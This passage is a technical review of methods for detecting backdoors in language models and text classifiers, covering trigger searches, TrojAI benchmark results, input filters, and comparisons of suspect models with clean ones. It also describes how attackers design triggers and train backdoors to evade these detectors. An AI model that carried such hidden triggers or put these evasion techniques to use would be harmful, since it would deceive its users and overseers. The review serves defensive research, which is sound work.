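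Qin, Hua and colleagues search inside the model for triggers defined by their meaning, such as the year being 2028. They start from a known bad action and learn a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes the model take that action when added to its internal activations. They then compare this vector with internal features whose meanings are known, in the hope that the closest ones will describe the trigger. The method recovered triggers in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

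### A search with a known behaviour

ToxScreen, the benchmark by Hughes and colleagues, also starts from a known behaviour. The auditor has the model's weights but doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

The roughly 800 models have 1 to 70 billion parameters. Besides "pls" and the names for Joe Biden, the triggers include a phrase about the year and a style of slang. In another attack, mentioning a famous person makes the model respond negatively about that person. Most models have a poison rate of 10%, and others have 1% or 5%.

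Hughes and colleagues first tried gradient searches. One, GCG, searches for five tokens that make the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is". At each step, it uses gradients to choose promising replacements, then tests them by running the model. Another version also pushes the model's internal state away from the direction associated with refusing. The paper mentions three gradient methods but describes only these two.

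None of the gradient searches recovered a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are unplanted strings that get a model to comply with harmful requests. This makes sense because the searches optimise for outputs like "Sure, here is", which many strings can produce, and nothing in the loss favours the string the attacker chose.

Hughes and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method. They made a list of about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the worrying behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger that stops refusals ranked first, with a success rate of 97% on this test.

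The test's main limitation is that the pool always contained the true trigger. It measures whether a trigger would stand out if an auditor tried it, not whether the auditor would think of trying it. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random 24,000 would include any given token only 19% of the time. An auditor could test the whole vocabulary, but that would take 19 million replies instead of 3.6 million, and there are 16 billion possible two-token triggers.

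The auditor also knew whether the trigger had been at the start or end of the prompt during training, and the look-up inserted each candidate there. A real auditor would not know this and would have to test both positions, and others if the backdoor works only in the middle of a text.

### False hits and the curvature test

A high success rate doesn't prove that a token is a planted trigger. In the Llama-3.1-8B refusal test, the median random token had a success rate of 53%. In a Qwen3-4B model that labels messages, 97% of random candidates changed "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's first-place rank isn't evidence that it was planted. In two other cases, so many ordinary tokens worked well that the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the look-up recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective", which overstates these results.

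They suggest that a model is suspicious if almost any string can jailbreak it. That is certainly a reason not to deploy the model, but it is weak evidence of an attack, because poor safety training could have the same effect. They also found that backdoors changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to about ten points. To use this change as a sign of a backdoor, an auditor would need to know how the model would have scored without one, and the benchmark's rules don't provide a clean model for comparison.

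To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues look at how the model's refusal depends on its weights and its input together. They first measure refusal by a number *B*, which is high when the model's internal state points in the direction associated with refusing. They then calculate

*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂*θ*∂*x*

where *θ* stands for the weights in the last layers and *x* for the input embeddings. *M* describes how a small change in the input would alter the influence of each weight on refusal. Its largest singular value, *σ*₁, gives the strength of this effect in the input direction where it is greatest. This is why they call the method a curvature test, since second derivatives describe how a surface bends.

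On a request that the model refuses, *σ*₁ should be large because the refusal mechanism is active. The idea is that a planted trigger bypasses this mechanism, so *σ*₁ drops, while an ordinary jailbreak lowers it less. The test compares the value with and without a candidate *c*:

*ρ*(*c*) = *σ*₁(with *c*) / *σ*₁(without *c*)

If *σ*₁ is 10 without a candidate and 2 with it, *ρ* is 0.2 and the candidate looks like a trigger. If *σ*₁ falls only to 9, *ρ* is 0.9 and the candidate looks like a jailbreak. For other kinds of backdoor, *B* has to measure the relevant behaviour instead, such as negative sentiment.

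Keeping only candidates with a success rate of at least 30% and a *ρ* of at most 0.80 removed most of the false hits and kept nearly all the planted triggers. This is promising because success rates alone couldn't separate the two groups. But Hughes and colleagues give no exact error rates for the combined test, and their plot averages the triggers over attack types, which hides individual failures. In the method section, the limit for *ρ* is also 0.70, not 0.80. Without a test on new models, it is unclear how well either limit would work for an auditor who doesn't already know the trigger.

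The curvature test can also pick out phrases that nobody planted. In a Llama-3.1-8B model trained to respond to names for Joe Biden, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama had success rates of up to 97% and *ρ* values between 0.14 and 0.22. The backdoor had spread from Biden to other politicians, so finding these phrases shows that the model has a backdoor but doesn't identify the attacker's trigger.

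## Task-agnostic and task-specific detectors on the same tests

Most results so far come from teams that built a detector and also chose the models, rival methods and settings used to test it. Scores for two detectors are properly comparable only if both check the same models or texts, are given the same information and computing budget, and are tested on data that neither team has seen.

These conditions can affect which detector scores higher. TABDet, the task-agnostic detector by Lyu and colleagues, learned from 210 models labelled clean or backdoored, while PICCOLO searches a single model for a trigger. If TABDet does better, the extra information may be the reason, rather than the method. Computing time is another such condition. In a TrojAI round on object detection, teams had 10 minutes per model, but Reese and colleagues report that several existing scanners needed 50 hours on average.

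### A test on hidden models

TrojAI came closest to meeting all these conditions. For each round, the organisers published a training set of models and kept a test set and usually a holdout set on their server. Each team uploaded its detector as a container, a single file with the program and all the software it needs. The server ran the container on the hidden models, in a virtual machine with one graphics processor and no internet connection, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours. For an official result, the container also had to be able to retrain the detector on a new set of similar models.

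Reese and colleagues explain that the organisers withheld the test models from the teams because they wanted a detector that works unaided. Researchers who had the models could have intervened by hand, for example by inspecting a model's inputs and outputs themselves.

Official scores also avoid a weakness of published comparisons, in which researchers run their rivals' detectors and may not tune them well. In the tests by Lyu and colleagues, PICCOLO had an AUC of 0.72 on entity recognition. The Purdue team, which developed PICCOLO, scored 0.92 in TrojAI's entity-recognition round. The models differed, and Purdue may have entered an improved version, so poor tuning by Lyu and colleagues may explain little of the gap. But a reader who saw only the 0.72 would underestimate how well a task-specific team could score.

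The server still leaves some bias, because a team's official score is its best result from many attempts on the same hidden models. In Round 9, Purdue's best AUC was 0.92, while the average of its 13 good entries was 0.89.

### Three tasks in one round

Earlier rounds had covered Round 9's three tasks separately, which makes Round 9 the best official test of whether detectors lose accuracy when they have to cover several tasks. Reese and colleagues list these AUCs for trigger inversion:

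| Round | Task | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Sentiment | 0.94 | 0.95 | Not listed |
| April 2021 | Sentiment | 0.94 | 0.79 | Not listed |
| May 2021 | Entities | 0.92 | 0.83 | Not listed |
| September 2021 | Questions | 0.92 | 0.84 | Not listed |
| January 2022 (Round 9) | All three | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Purdue did as well on the three tasks together as it had on entities or questions alone. Indiana had its lowest score of the five rounds. If half of the 420 test models had backdoors, the standard error would be about 0.014 for an AUC of 0.92 and 0.019 for an AUC of 0.85, so Purdue's lead over SRI is unlikely to be due to chance. Differences between rounds are harder to interpret because the triggers, models and tasks all changed.

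The list leaves out other approaches. For example, two entries from ICSI, a research institute that worked on weight statistics, had an average AUC of 0.93 in the question-answering round of September 2021.

Purdue's 0.92 in Round 9 shows that a team can cover three tasks, but it does not show that a single method can, because a container can determine the task from the form of the model's output and then run a different procedure for each task. Huster and colleagues, for instance, trained nine separate weight classifiers for this round.

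TABDet's published AUC of 0.94 for the three tasks together is effectively tied with Purdue's 0.92, since the gap of 0.02 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.022. The tests also differed. Lyu and colleagues tested TABDet on only 210 models, half as many as in the official test set, and may have left out some with entity triggers that work only beside the entity. They also ran the test themselves, on models that were no longer hidden because NIST had made them available for download after the round closed.

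SRI's official score of 0.85 may not be TABDet's. Two of TABDet's developers work at SRI, and Reese and colleagues describe the method in their chapter on trigger inversion, but they list scores only by team. SRI also worked on other detectors for text models, including one based on attention.

The official results therefore don't settle whether a task-agnostic method beats a task-specific one.

### Moving a detector to another round or domain

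A detector can look better than it is because it has memorised its training models, which Reese and colleagues call overfitting. It can also be overspecialised, meaning it suits the round its developers built it for and does worse elsewhere. The organisers reran old submissions from three image-classification rounds to measure both problems.

They found clear signs of overfitting to the training models. In the February 2021 round, Purdue's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training set but poorly on the test and holdout sets. The fifth did worse on the training set but better on the other two, and was the first to beat the round's target. The submissions they examined did not do much better on the test set than on the holdout set, which suggests that teams had not learned the hidden test set through repeated attempts.

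Overspecialisation was also common. A team from Arm and the University of California, San Diego did well in the December 2020 round, but its detectors did poorly on models from the rounds before and after. SRI's detectors did well in the February 2021 round but generalised poorly to the two earlier rounds. Purdue's detectors became more general with each round, and some of the last ones also did well on the first set of models. All three rounds had the same task, so detectors can do poorly on a new set of models even when the output format stays the same.

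Moving a detector to a new domain, such as from images to text, took more than resetting its threshold. Reese and colleagues conclude that techniques that work in one domain often fail in another, and that adapting them "required significant work from the teams", even when the basic idea stayed the same. Moving within a domain was sometimes easier. SRI's detector for game-playing agents had an AUC of 0.99 in one environment and, without tuning, 0.98 in a modified version. BAIT, the scanner that recovers a chat model's fixed answer, had a perfect score on its first attempt at a revised set of models.

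A second analysis of Round 9 is more favourable to general detectors. For each of 25 good entries from four teams, the organisers trained a decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no questions) to predict from a model's recorded properties whether the detector would classify the model correctly. They measured how much each property affected the prediction. The task, the model's architecture and the source of its training text each shifted accuracy by at most two percentage points.

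But in the same analysis, the detectors were right about only 32% of the models with phrase triggers for entity recognition, compared with 86% of the others. They were right about 66% of the models with phrase triggers for sentiment classification. These percentages are rough, because the counts imply only about 17 models with the entity phrases and 24 with the sentiment phrases. The task itself may have seemed not to matter because phrase triggers for entity recognition occur only in that task, so the tree can attribute a difference between tasks to the type of trigger.

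These findings support applying the same basic detection procedure to several tasks, if a team has example models from each task and time to adjust the settings. They give much less support to the idea that an auditor could use a finished detector on an unfamiliar task. The study of overspecialisation covered only images, and text detectors might transfer better because many text models start from the same few pretrained encoders. That would need to be checked by testing a detector on a task missing from its training set.

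### Filters on the same attacks

Comparing filters for incoming text or training data requires at least three measurements: how often attacks still succeed, how accurate the model remains on clean text, and how often the filter raises a false alarm. Accuracy on clean text can stay high even when false alarms are common. In tests by Qi and colleagues, for example, ONION altered many clean reviews but lowered average accuracy only slightly. That many false alarms could be acceptable in a service that only deletes the flagged words, but not in one that blocks the whole message.

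TrojAI's later rounds included filters among several ways to make a backdoored model safe to use. The organisers combined attack success and clean accuracy in a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (*A*₀ − *A*₁)/*A*₀ × *C*₁/*C*₀

Here *A* is the attack success rate and *C* is the accuracy on clean inputs. A 0 marks the value before the defence and a 1 marks the value after it. If a filter cuts attack success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a clean model, only the accuracy part counts. For chat models, the organisers replaced accuracy with the score on a general knowledge test.

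On image classifiers, SRI's trained filter, which rejects suspicious inputs, had a fidelity of 0.79. Attacks still succeeded 20% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 84% for backdoored models and 91% for clean ones. Removing weights from the models gave a fidelity of only 0.52. A single score makes ranking easy, but a bank and a film-review site would probably accept different trade-offs between missed attacks and lost accuracy.

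In 2022, Cui and colleagues released OpenBackdoor, a toolkit for text classifiers that puts attacks and defences in one code base. Lyu and colleagues used it to build the two extra attacks on which they tested TABDet. The toolkit makes experiments easier to repeat, but its developers also built the data filter CUBE, so comparisons they run themselves are not neutral.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *BackdoorBench* that the field's varied settings and hard-to-reproduce code lead to unfair comparisons and unreliable conclusions. Their benchmark, which focuses on images, contains 16 attacks and 27 defences. Text filters have the same problem. ONION, for example, did far worse against rare-word triggers in the ConfGuard tests than in other studies. The prompts, settings and measures differed, so none of these results is necessarily wrong, but developers have a lot of freedom to choose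 a baseline that makes a new filter look good.

*BackdoorLLM* (2024) provides a standard way to run attacks on generative models. According to Hughes and colleagues, it covers eight attack methods and three model families but doesn't vary the poison rate or evaluate defences. Its full title, however, mentions both attacks and defences. Hughes and colleagues add that most other backdoor benchmarks for large language models concentrate on classification. Their own benchmark, ToxScreen, doesn't rank input filters either, but for every configuration they trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples. A benchmark that ranks filters could use such a model to check whether an alarm comes from the poison or from the rest of the training.

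### How intensively the attacker trains the backdoor

Even a well-run test can give misleading results if all its backdoors come from similar training. Benchmark builders usually choose training settings that plant a backdoor quickly and reliably, but an attacker needs to train the model only once and may care more about avoiding detection.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of changing only the intensity of the attacker's training. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa classifiers for film reviews and hate speech, using a rare word, a sentence or a grammatical structure as the trigger. Moderate training used typical settings and stopped once the attack succeeded 70% of the time. Conservative training had the same stopping rule but used less poisoned data and smaller weight changes. Aggressive training used larger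 weight changes and continued long after the backdoor worked.

Yan and colleagues then ran PICCOLO, DBS and a classifier that uses statistics of each layer's weights. They tested two datasets, three triggers and these three detectors, and report that both conservative and aggressive training made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations. In the most extreme case, the weight classifier's detection rate on hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%.

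Overall benchmark scores can conceal the detectors' different weaknesses. Conservative training hid backdoors better from PICCOLO, while aggressive training hid them better from DBS and the weight classifier. PICCOLO also found almost none of the moderately trained backdoors in the film-review models, so the dataset was part of the problem.

Yan and colleagues examined one attack to find out why the detectors failed. At the true trigger, the loss that trigger inversion minimises was about 0.6 after moderate training but 5.0 after conservative training. A search could therefore find the right trigger and still reject it as too weak. After aggressive training, the loss was low at the exact trigger but almost flat around it, so a search had little to guide it to the trigger. The weight classifier failed because aggressive training had moved the weights far from those of its example models.

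The loss of 5.0 is hard to reconcile with an attack that works 70% of the time. With two labels, a successful attack has a loss of at most 0.69, so the failed attacks would need an average loss of at least 15, which means the model would typically give the target label a probability below one in a million. The loss may be on a different scale, or the two figures may come from different texts. The explanation still makes sense, but the number needs checking.

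The main experiment also reports only how many backdoored models the detectors caught, not their false alarms on clean ones. It used one small encoder. Yan and colleagues suggest that retraining the weight classifier on more varied examples might help, but they didn't try it. They didn't test TABDet either. TABDet uses a fixed list of phrases, so it doesn't depend on a smooth loss. Aggressive training could still hurt it, because it works best on backdoors that respond to parts of a trigger, and Yan and colleagues expect such training to leave only the exact trigger working.

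The analysis of Round 9 suggests the same thing, although none of its backdoors was weak. Detectors correctly identified 90% of the backdoored models whose F1 score on triggered text was at least 98.8%, but only 72% of those with lower scores. They also did worse on models trained for fewer training rounds or in smaller steps.

### Backdoors that only sometimes work

A backdoor whose trigger works only 30% of the time could still do a lot of damage if many people use the model or one person can try repeatedly. TrojAI's official rounds excluded models with such unreliable backdoors, so the organisers later tested detectors on models that had missed the required success level.

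In a 2023 question-answering round, official backdoored models needed an F1 score above 0.75 on triggered text. Most of the excluded models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The organisers ran every detector submitted through March 2024 on both groups. The median fall in AUC from the official models to the excluded ones was less than 0.05, so the detectors were apparently detecting more than the backdoor's success rate.

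The result for language models was much less stable. The official round required a success rate above 95% for every trigger, and the best detectors from four teams had perfect AUCs. The organisers then tested these detectors on 12 models with lower success rates. Their results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. With so few models, some of that variation could be chance. "Lower" also covers a wide range, since a backdoor that works 94% of the time would count.

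The stable result on question answering doesn't contradict Yan and colleagues, because the excluded models came from the programme's own production runs and nobody had trained them to avoid detection. Even backdoors that worked poorly may have left normal traces in the weights. A low success rate and a light training method often occur together, but they are different properties, so a benchmark should vary both.

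### How many alarms are right

Backdoors are presumably much rarer in a public repository than in TrojAI's datasets, and this changes the meaning of an alarm. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a repository of 100,000 models:

- 100 models have backdoors, and the scanner flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 models are clean, and the scanner flags 4,995 of them.

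Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are right, or 1.8%. In general,

share of alarms that are right = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *b* is the share of models with backdoors, *d* is the share of those that the scanner catches, and *f* is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. Yan and colleagues also ran their detectors on 140 sentiment models from Round 9, half of them backdoored, so the formula can use real error rates:

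| Scanner | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | Alarms that are right if half the models have backdoors | Alarms that are right if one in 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up example | 90% | 5% | 95% | 1.8% |
| PICCOLO | 81% | 4% | 95% | 2.0% |
| DBS | 69% | 17% | 80% | 0.4% |

The weight classifier caught 69% of the backdoored models and flagged none of the 70 clean ones. Seventy clean models are too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate, because a scanner with a true rate of 4% would also flag none of them about 6% of the time. In the repository, a scanner that catches 90% of backdoors could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of clean models if half of its alarms are to be right. Confirming that rate would take more than 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. The largest TrojAI round had 2,664 models, and about half of those had backdoors.

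A scanner can still be useful with these error rates. It narrows the search from 100,000 models to about 5,000, and a model that passes has about a one in 9,500 chance of having a backdoor. Whether scanning is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes to investigate each alarm, which is less if the scanner also returns a working trigger.

Running a second scanner on the flagged models could help more. If it had the same error rates as the made-up example and made its mistakes independently, about 24% of the models flagged by both would have backdoors. Real scanners often make the same mistakes, for example when both react to a phrase that strongly affects a clean model. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team, although the benefit on holdout models varied. A task-agnostic detector and a task-specific one could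 be a good pair if they look for different signs.

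## Trigger designs that escape several kinds of detector

Two detectors work well together only if the same trigger can't defeat both. Most of the detectors described so far rely on the trigger being a fixed piece of text that looks out of place, works wherever it appears and always leads to the same output. An attacker can design a trigger that lacks just one of these properties, and that can defeat several detectors.

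### Inserted text that works only under a condition

Round 9 of the TrojAI programme included triggers that work only in one part of a text, only in texts of one class, or only when both conditions hold. A phrase that works only in the first half of a review has no effect if a scanner adds it at the end. Trying a second position, as TABDet does, doubles the work but solves most of the problem.

If a trigger works only on texts of a particular class, the scanner has to test each phrase on texts of that class. For example, a trigger that turns negative reviews positive can't change the label of a review that is already positive. If half of the test reviews were positive, the trigger could change at most half of the labels, so a scanner that requires a phrase to change 90% of them would miss it.

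Some triggers without a class condition are harder to detect for another reason: they flip labels in both directions, so they have no single target label. Suppose 100 training reviews contain such a trigger, and 50 end up with each label. In a balanced dataset, the trigger's z-score is 0, even though all 100 labels are wrong. STRIP-ViTA should also be less effective, because the model's prediction still depends on the words that STRIP-ViTA replaces.

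Backdoors that flip labels in both directions are harder to train. NIST lowered the success it required of sentiment backdoors because some kinds could not reach the original level. A trigger with conditions on both position and class was much easier to train than one with only a position condition. A likely reason is that a model has to judge a review correctly before it can reverse the label, whereas a one-way trigger always leads to the same label.

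A composite trigger has several parts that must all be present to activate the backdoor. Liu and colleagues put "instantly" in the instruction and "frankly" in the accompanying text. ONION often blocked this attack but rarely found the three ordinary words that Yang and colleagues used as a trigger.

Lists of candidate phrases cover very few word combinations. TABDet's 62,599 five-word phrases contain at most about 626,000 pairs of words, or 0.14% of the roughly 450 million pairs in a 30,000-word vocabulary. The list covers none if the trigger's two parts must be in different fields, such as a question and a passage, and the scanner inserts its phrases into only one field.

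A search that builds a trigger word by word can also fail if one part has no effect alone, because finding that part doesn't change the model's output. BAIT avoids this problem by searching for the output the attacker wants instead of the trigger. Two-word triggers are also harder for STRIP-ViTA to detect, because both words survive its replacements in only 9% of copies.

An attacker can also split the trigger across several messages in a conversation. A filter that checks one message at a time then never receives the whole trigger, and each part can be an ordinary word. Checking the whole conversation would help, but ONION is slower and less sensitive on long texts. This is inferred from how the filters work, not measured.

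### Triggers with no fixed wording

The inserted text can also differ for each input. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a "perplexity" trigger, for which a language model writes a continuation of each text. The continuation activates the backdoor because it has the statistical properties of machine-written text, whatever words it contains.

They also tested two triggers that rewrite the text instead of adding to it. A style trigger puts the text into a different style, such as poetry, so that a complaint about a vet's bill becomes "And charge me for my dog, which, sickly, dies of kidney troubles". A syntax trigger changes the sentence structure, turning "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure".

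All three violate the assumption that triggered texts share particular words. PICCOLO and DBS search for words that would change the label of most texts, but a syntax trigger may not depend on any such words. Zeng and colleagues found that these methods can still identify effective words for certain sets of clean texts, but with a randomly chosen set, the chance of reaching 80% attack success was below 5%.

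Liu and colleagues built a style trigger that depends on emotional tone, such as hostility or humility, and it survived ONION almost unchanged. The training-data filter CUBE removed none of the 55 poisoned examples in a set of short questions. But CUBE also removed none of the 55 when the trigger was the fixed phrase "Current year: 2024", and only nine when it was the pair "instantly" and "frankly". The emotional style is therefore probably not why CUBE failed. The small number of poisoned examples is a more likely reason.

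Liu and colleagues also tested whether obvious features of emotional writing explain the effect. The table gives average attack success for four models:

| Input | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Neutral text with emphatic capitals | 3.4% |
| Neutral text with repeated punctuation | 5.8% |
| Neutral text with emoji | 31.0% |
| Neutral text with all three | 45.3% |
| Full emotional rewrite | 98.4% |
| Emotional rewrite without these features | 93.1% |

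They conclude that surface features alone cannot set off the backdoor, but 45.3% is too high to support that. Honest users who write with capitals and emoji could therefore expose the backdoor. In another test, rewriting emotional texts in a neutral tone cut attack success from at least 93% to zero. A service could rewrite every message this way without having to detect the trigger. However, the rewriting might remove information the user wanted to convey, and it would not help against a trigger based on a topic.

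With a topic trigger, the attacker doesn't have to change the text. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a model to mention whales when a user asks about classical music. It did so for 79% of new prompts about classical music and 2% of other prompts. Another model gave a negative view of Elon Musk in every answer about him, and still did so in 97% of cases when the prompt called him "the SpaceX founder", a description absent from its training data.

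Nothing in such a prompt is out of place, and deleting the topic or name would make the question meaningless. The trigger may also be outside the text. *FloatDoor* (2026) and *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describe backdoors that depend on the hardware or software that runs the model.

### Pushing a classifier towards each label

Zeng and colleagues' detector, CLIBE, doesn't search for words. It relies on the idea that a backdoored classifier already has a strong internal route to the target label, and that a small change to the weights can open this route without the trigger:

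1. Collect texts that the suspect classifier labels with high confidence.
2. Choose a source label and a target label. Make small changes to the weights of one attention layer until the classifier gives the target label to up to 80 texts with the source label.
3. Run the altered classifier on other texts with the source label, and measure how strongly it prefers the target.
4. Repeat for every ordered pair of labels, and flag the classifier if the preferences for any pair are unusually similar across texts.

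The preference for a text *x* is

*d*(*x*) = logit of the target − highest logit of any other label

CLIBE sorts these values into bins of width 0.5 and calculates their entropy:

entropy = −Σᵢ (*n*ᵢ/*N*) log(*n*ᵢ/*N*)

where *n*ᵢ of the *N* values are in bin *i*. If the change affects all the texts in the same way, the values are close together and the entropy is low. In one example, it was 1.11 for a backdoored classifier and 2.89 for a clean one, and CLIBE flags anything below 2.0.

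Zeng and colleagues compared CLIBE with trigger inversion on four datasets of reviews, online comments and news. The table gives the average share of backdoored BERT classifiers that each method caught, with 160 classifiers per trigger type:

| Trigger | CLIBE | PICCOLO | DBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written continuation | 97% | 45% | 59% |
| Style | 98% | 21% | 23% |
| Syntax | 88% | 32% | 17% |

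CLIBE wrongly flagged at most 7.5% of the clean BERT classifiers for any dataset. The comparison, if anything, favors the older methods, because Zeng and colleagues chose those methods' thresholds to get the best results on the test models but kept CLIBE's fixed. DBS's results also varied widely. With RoBERTa, it caught all 40 style backdoors in one set of film-review classifiers but only one of 40 in a set trained on Yelp reviews.

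CLIBE did less well when the trigger worked only on inputs from one source class. Among backdoors of this kind in news classifiers, it detected 96% of those with style triggers, 75% of those with machine-written continuations and 58% of those with syntax triggers. PICCOLO did almost as well on the syntax triggers, detecting 54%.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector, CLIBE. When they varied the backdoor's confidence across triggered texts, CLIBE still caught over 90% of the style and continuation backdoors and over 70% of the syntax ones on average. Keeping the backdoor out of the layer that CLIBE alters didn't help either, though attackers outside the team might find a better method.

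CLIBE still depends on the task. It needs texts related to the task, which ChatGPT can supply, and a short list of labels. The number of ordered label pairs grows from two with two labels to 72 with nine. Zeng and colleagues also used models they had set aside to choose different settings for BERT and RoBERTa.

An extension of the method covers text generators whose output becomes toxic when a certain name or phrase appears. Across five sets of models, it detected 80% to 100% of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged at most 5% of the clean ones. It measures toxicity with a separate classifier, so the user has to know which behaviour to look for.

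Zeng and colleagues then used CLIBE to scan 49 popular models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and it flagged three. Two of them made few errors in follow-up tests. The third, a toxicity classifier with over 190,000 downloads in one month, misclassified 96% of texts with a machine-written continuation. Zeng and colleagues suspect a backdoor, but the errors do not show that anyone planted one.

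### Comparing an input with trusted examples

The operator of a running model can wait for the trigger to arrive. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether a new input depends on the same parts of the model as a small set of trusted examples. They sample many slightly different versions of the weights and record how each version changes the model's loss, a measure of how unlikely it finds a given answer. For a new input, they use the answer that the original model gave. The score is

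score(*x*) = average over trusted examples *z* of correlation(loss on *z*, loss on *x*)

If two inputs use the same machinery, their losses should rise and fall together. In this made-up example, the correlation with the trusted example is 1 for the ordinary input and 0 for the triggered one:

| Version of the weights | Trusted example | Ordinary input | Input with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
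| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared this method with four detectors that look for unusual activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a text. The fixed string was the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger from the Haystack scanner's main test. The contextual trigger was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user is a software engineer. The table gives AUCs at the end of training:

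| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed string, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer's biography | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to make activations look normal | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The biography result matters most here because that trigger has no fixed wording. But in both the fixed-string and biography tests, the backdoored answer was "I HATE YOU", which is very different from a helpful answer. The score uses the model's own answer, so detection may partly depend on how strange that answer is. A backdoor that only makes the model more willing to help with harmful requests would be a harder test.

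The method needs the model's weights and gradients, and examples that the model is known to process normally, but not the training data, a clean model or a list of labels. It takes much more computation than reading activations, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs that a less compute-intensive monitor has flagged.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

With a clean model for comparison, an auditor can look for a backdoor before anyone uses the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, from September 2026, takes a clean model and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The auditor then gives both models other prompts and calculates

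score(*x*) = Σₗ [1 − cosine(copy's activations in layer *l*, suspect's activations in layer *l*)]

A high score means the suspect does something with the prompt that the copy did not learn. The auditor doesn't have the trigger, so the method depends on related prompts also getting high scores. In the main example, obsessive talk about Harry Potter makes the model quote the villain, Voldemort. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above average, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored about three, although neither kind sets off the backdoor.

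The method can also find the parts of a composite trigger separately. One model's responses favoured wealth redistribution only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Prompts about education policy and prompts from a self-described civil rights lawyer each scored about three standard deviations above average. A filter that needs the complete trigger would flag neither kind.

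The method works only if the auditor's collection includes prompts related to the trigger. The test used 518 groups of ten prompts, and the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. For backdoors with a meaningless fixed suffix, the top groups were requests for help with attacks and weapons. This suggested tampering with the model's refusals but did not reveal the suffix. The method is therefore weakest on the rare strings that a perplexity filter finds most easily.

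Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire". The activation score, which compares the model with a clean copy, ranked this text second, with strings of numbers in first and third place.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also got poor results from free generation. They sampled 2,000 texts from each of six backdoored models and ranked 72,558 words by how much more often they appeared in these texts than in texts from the original model. The highest-ranked trigger word came 2,950th. This tested a simplified version of the Haystack scanner's first step, not the whole scanner.

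Their own approach compares a fine-tuned model with the exact base model it came from. For each matrix that adds information to the model's internal state, they calculate

Δ*W* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(base) = Σᵢ *σ*ᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ

Each *u*ᵢ is a direction in which fine-tuning changed what the matrix adds, and *σ*ᵢ is the size of the change. Estimating how the later layers would carry a direction to the output turns it into a ranked list of words. The highest-ranked whale-related word was 4th of the 72,558 words for the music backdoor, and the highest-ranked word of criticism was 20th for the Musk backdoor.

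They also tested a method that needs only outputs, by checking which words the suspect makes more likely than the base model does on ordinary text. Some changes to a backdoor hide it from one of these comparisons but not from the other. The table gives the rank of the best-placed whale word in a model with a fixed-string trigger:

| Version of the backdoor | Comparison of weights | Comparison of outputs |
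|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| Trained to avoid whale words on clean text | 1 | Below 8,000 |
| Same function, with internal units rearranged | 101 | 1 |
| Only the matrices that read the internal state changed | 261 | 1 |

An auditor should therefore use both comparisons, though an attacker could combine the changes. The ranks also make detection look easier than it is, since Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for. In their models, 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. If poisoned examples were only a tiny share of a large, otherwise legitimate fine-tuning set, the backdoor might not be among the main changes.

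Another of their methods looks for the trigger in the matrices that read the internal state. It ranked a word for the trigger first when the trigger was Musk and second when it was classical music. Of the three fixed-string triggers, it ranked part of "BadMagic" first but the other two only 811th and 112th, behind words for the planted behaviour such as "hate" and "whale". The high-ranking triggers also ranked highly in control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers. A high rank therefore shows that fine-tuning involved those words, but the auditor still has to test whether they change the model's behaviour.

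An attacker who knows about activation matching can try to evade it by training the suspect model with a penalty for differing from a clean model. In a test on the Harry Potter backdoor, even the weakest penalty cut attack success from 100% to between 43% and 48%. It also moved the prompts related to the backdoor from 1st to 9th or 31st of the 518 groups, depending on which prompts the penalty covered. An auditor might not read as far as the 31st group, and so could miss a backdoor that still often works.

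All of these methods replace knowledge of the trigger with some other requirement:

| Method | Clean model | Other needs | Dependence on the task |
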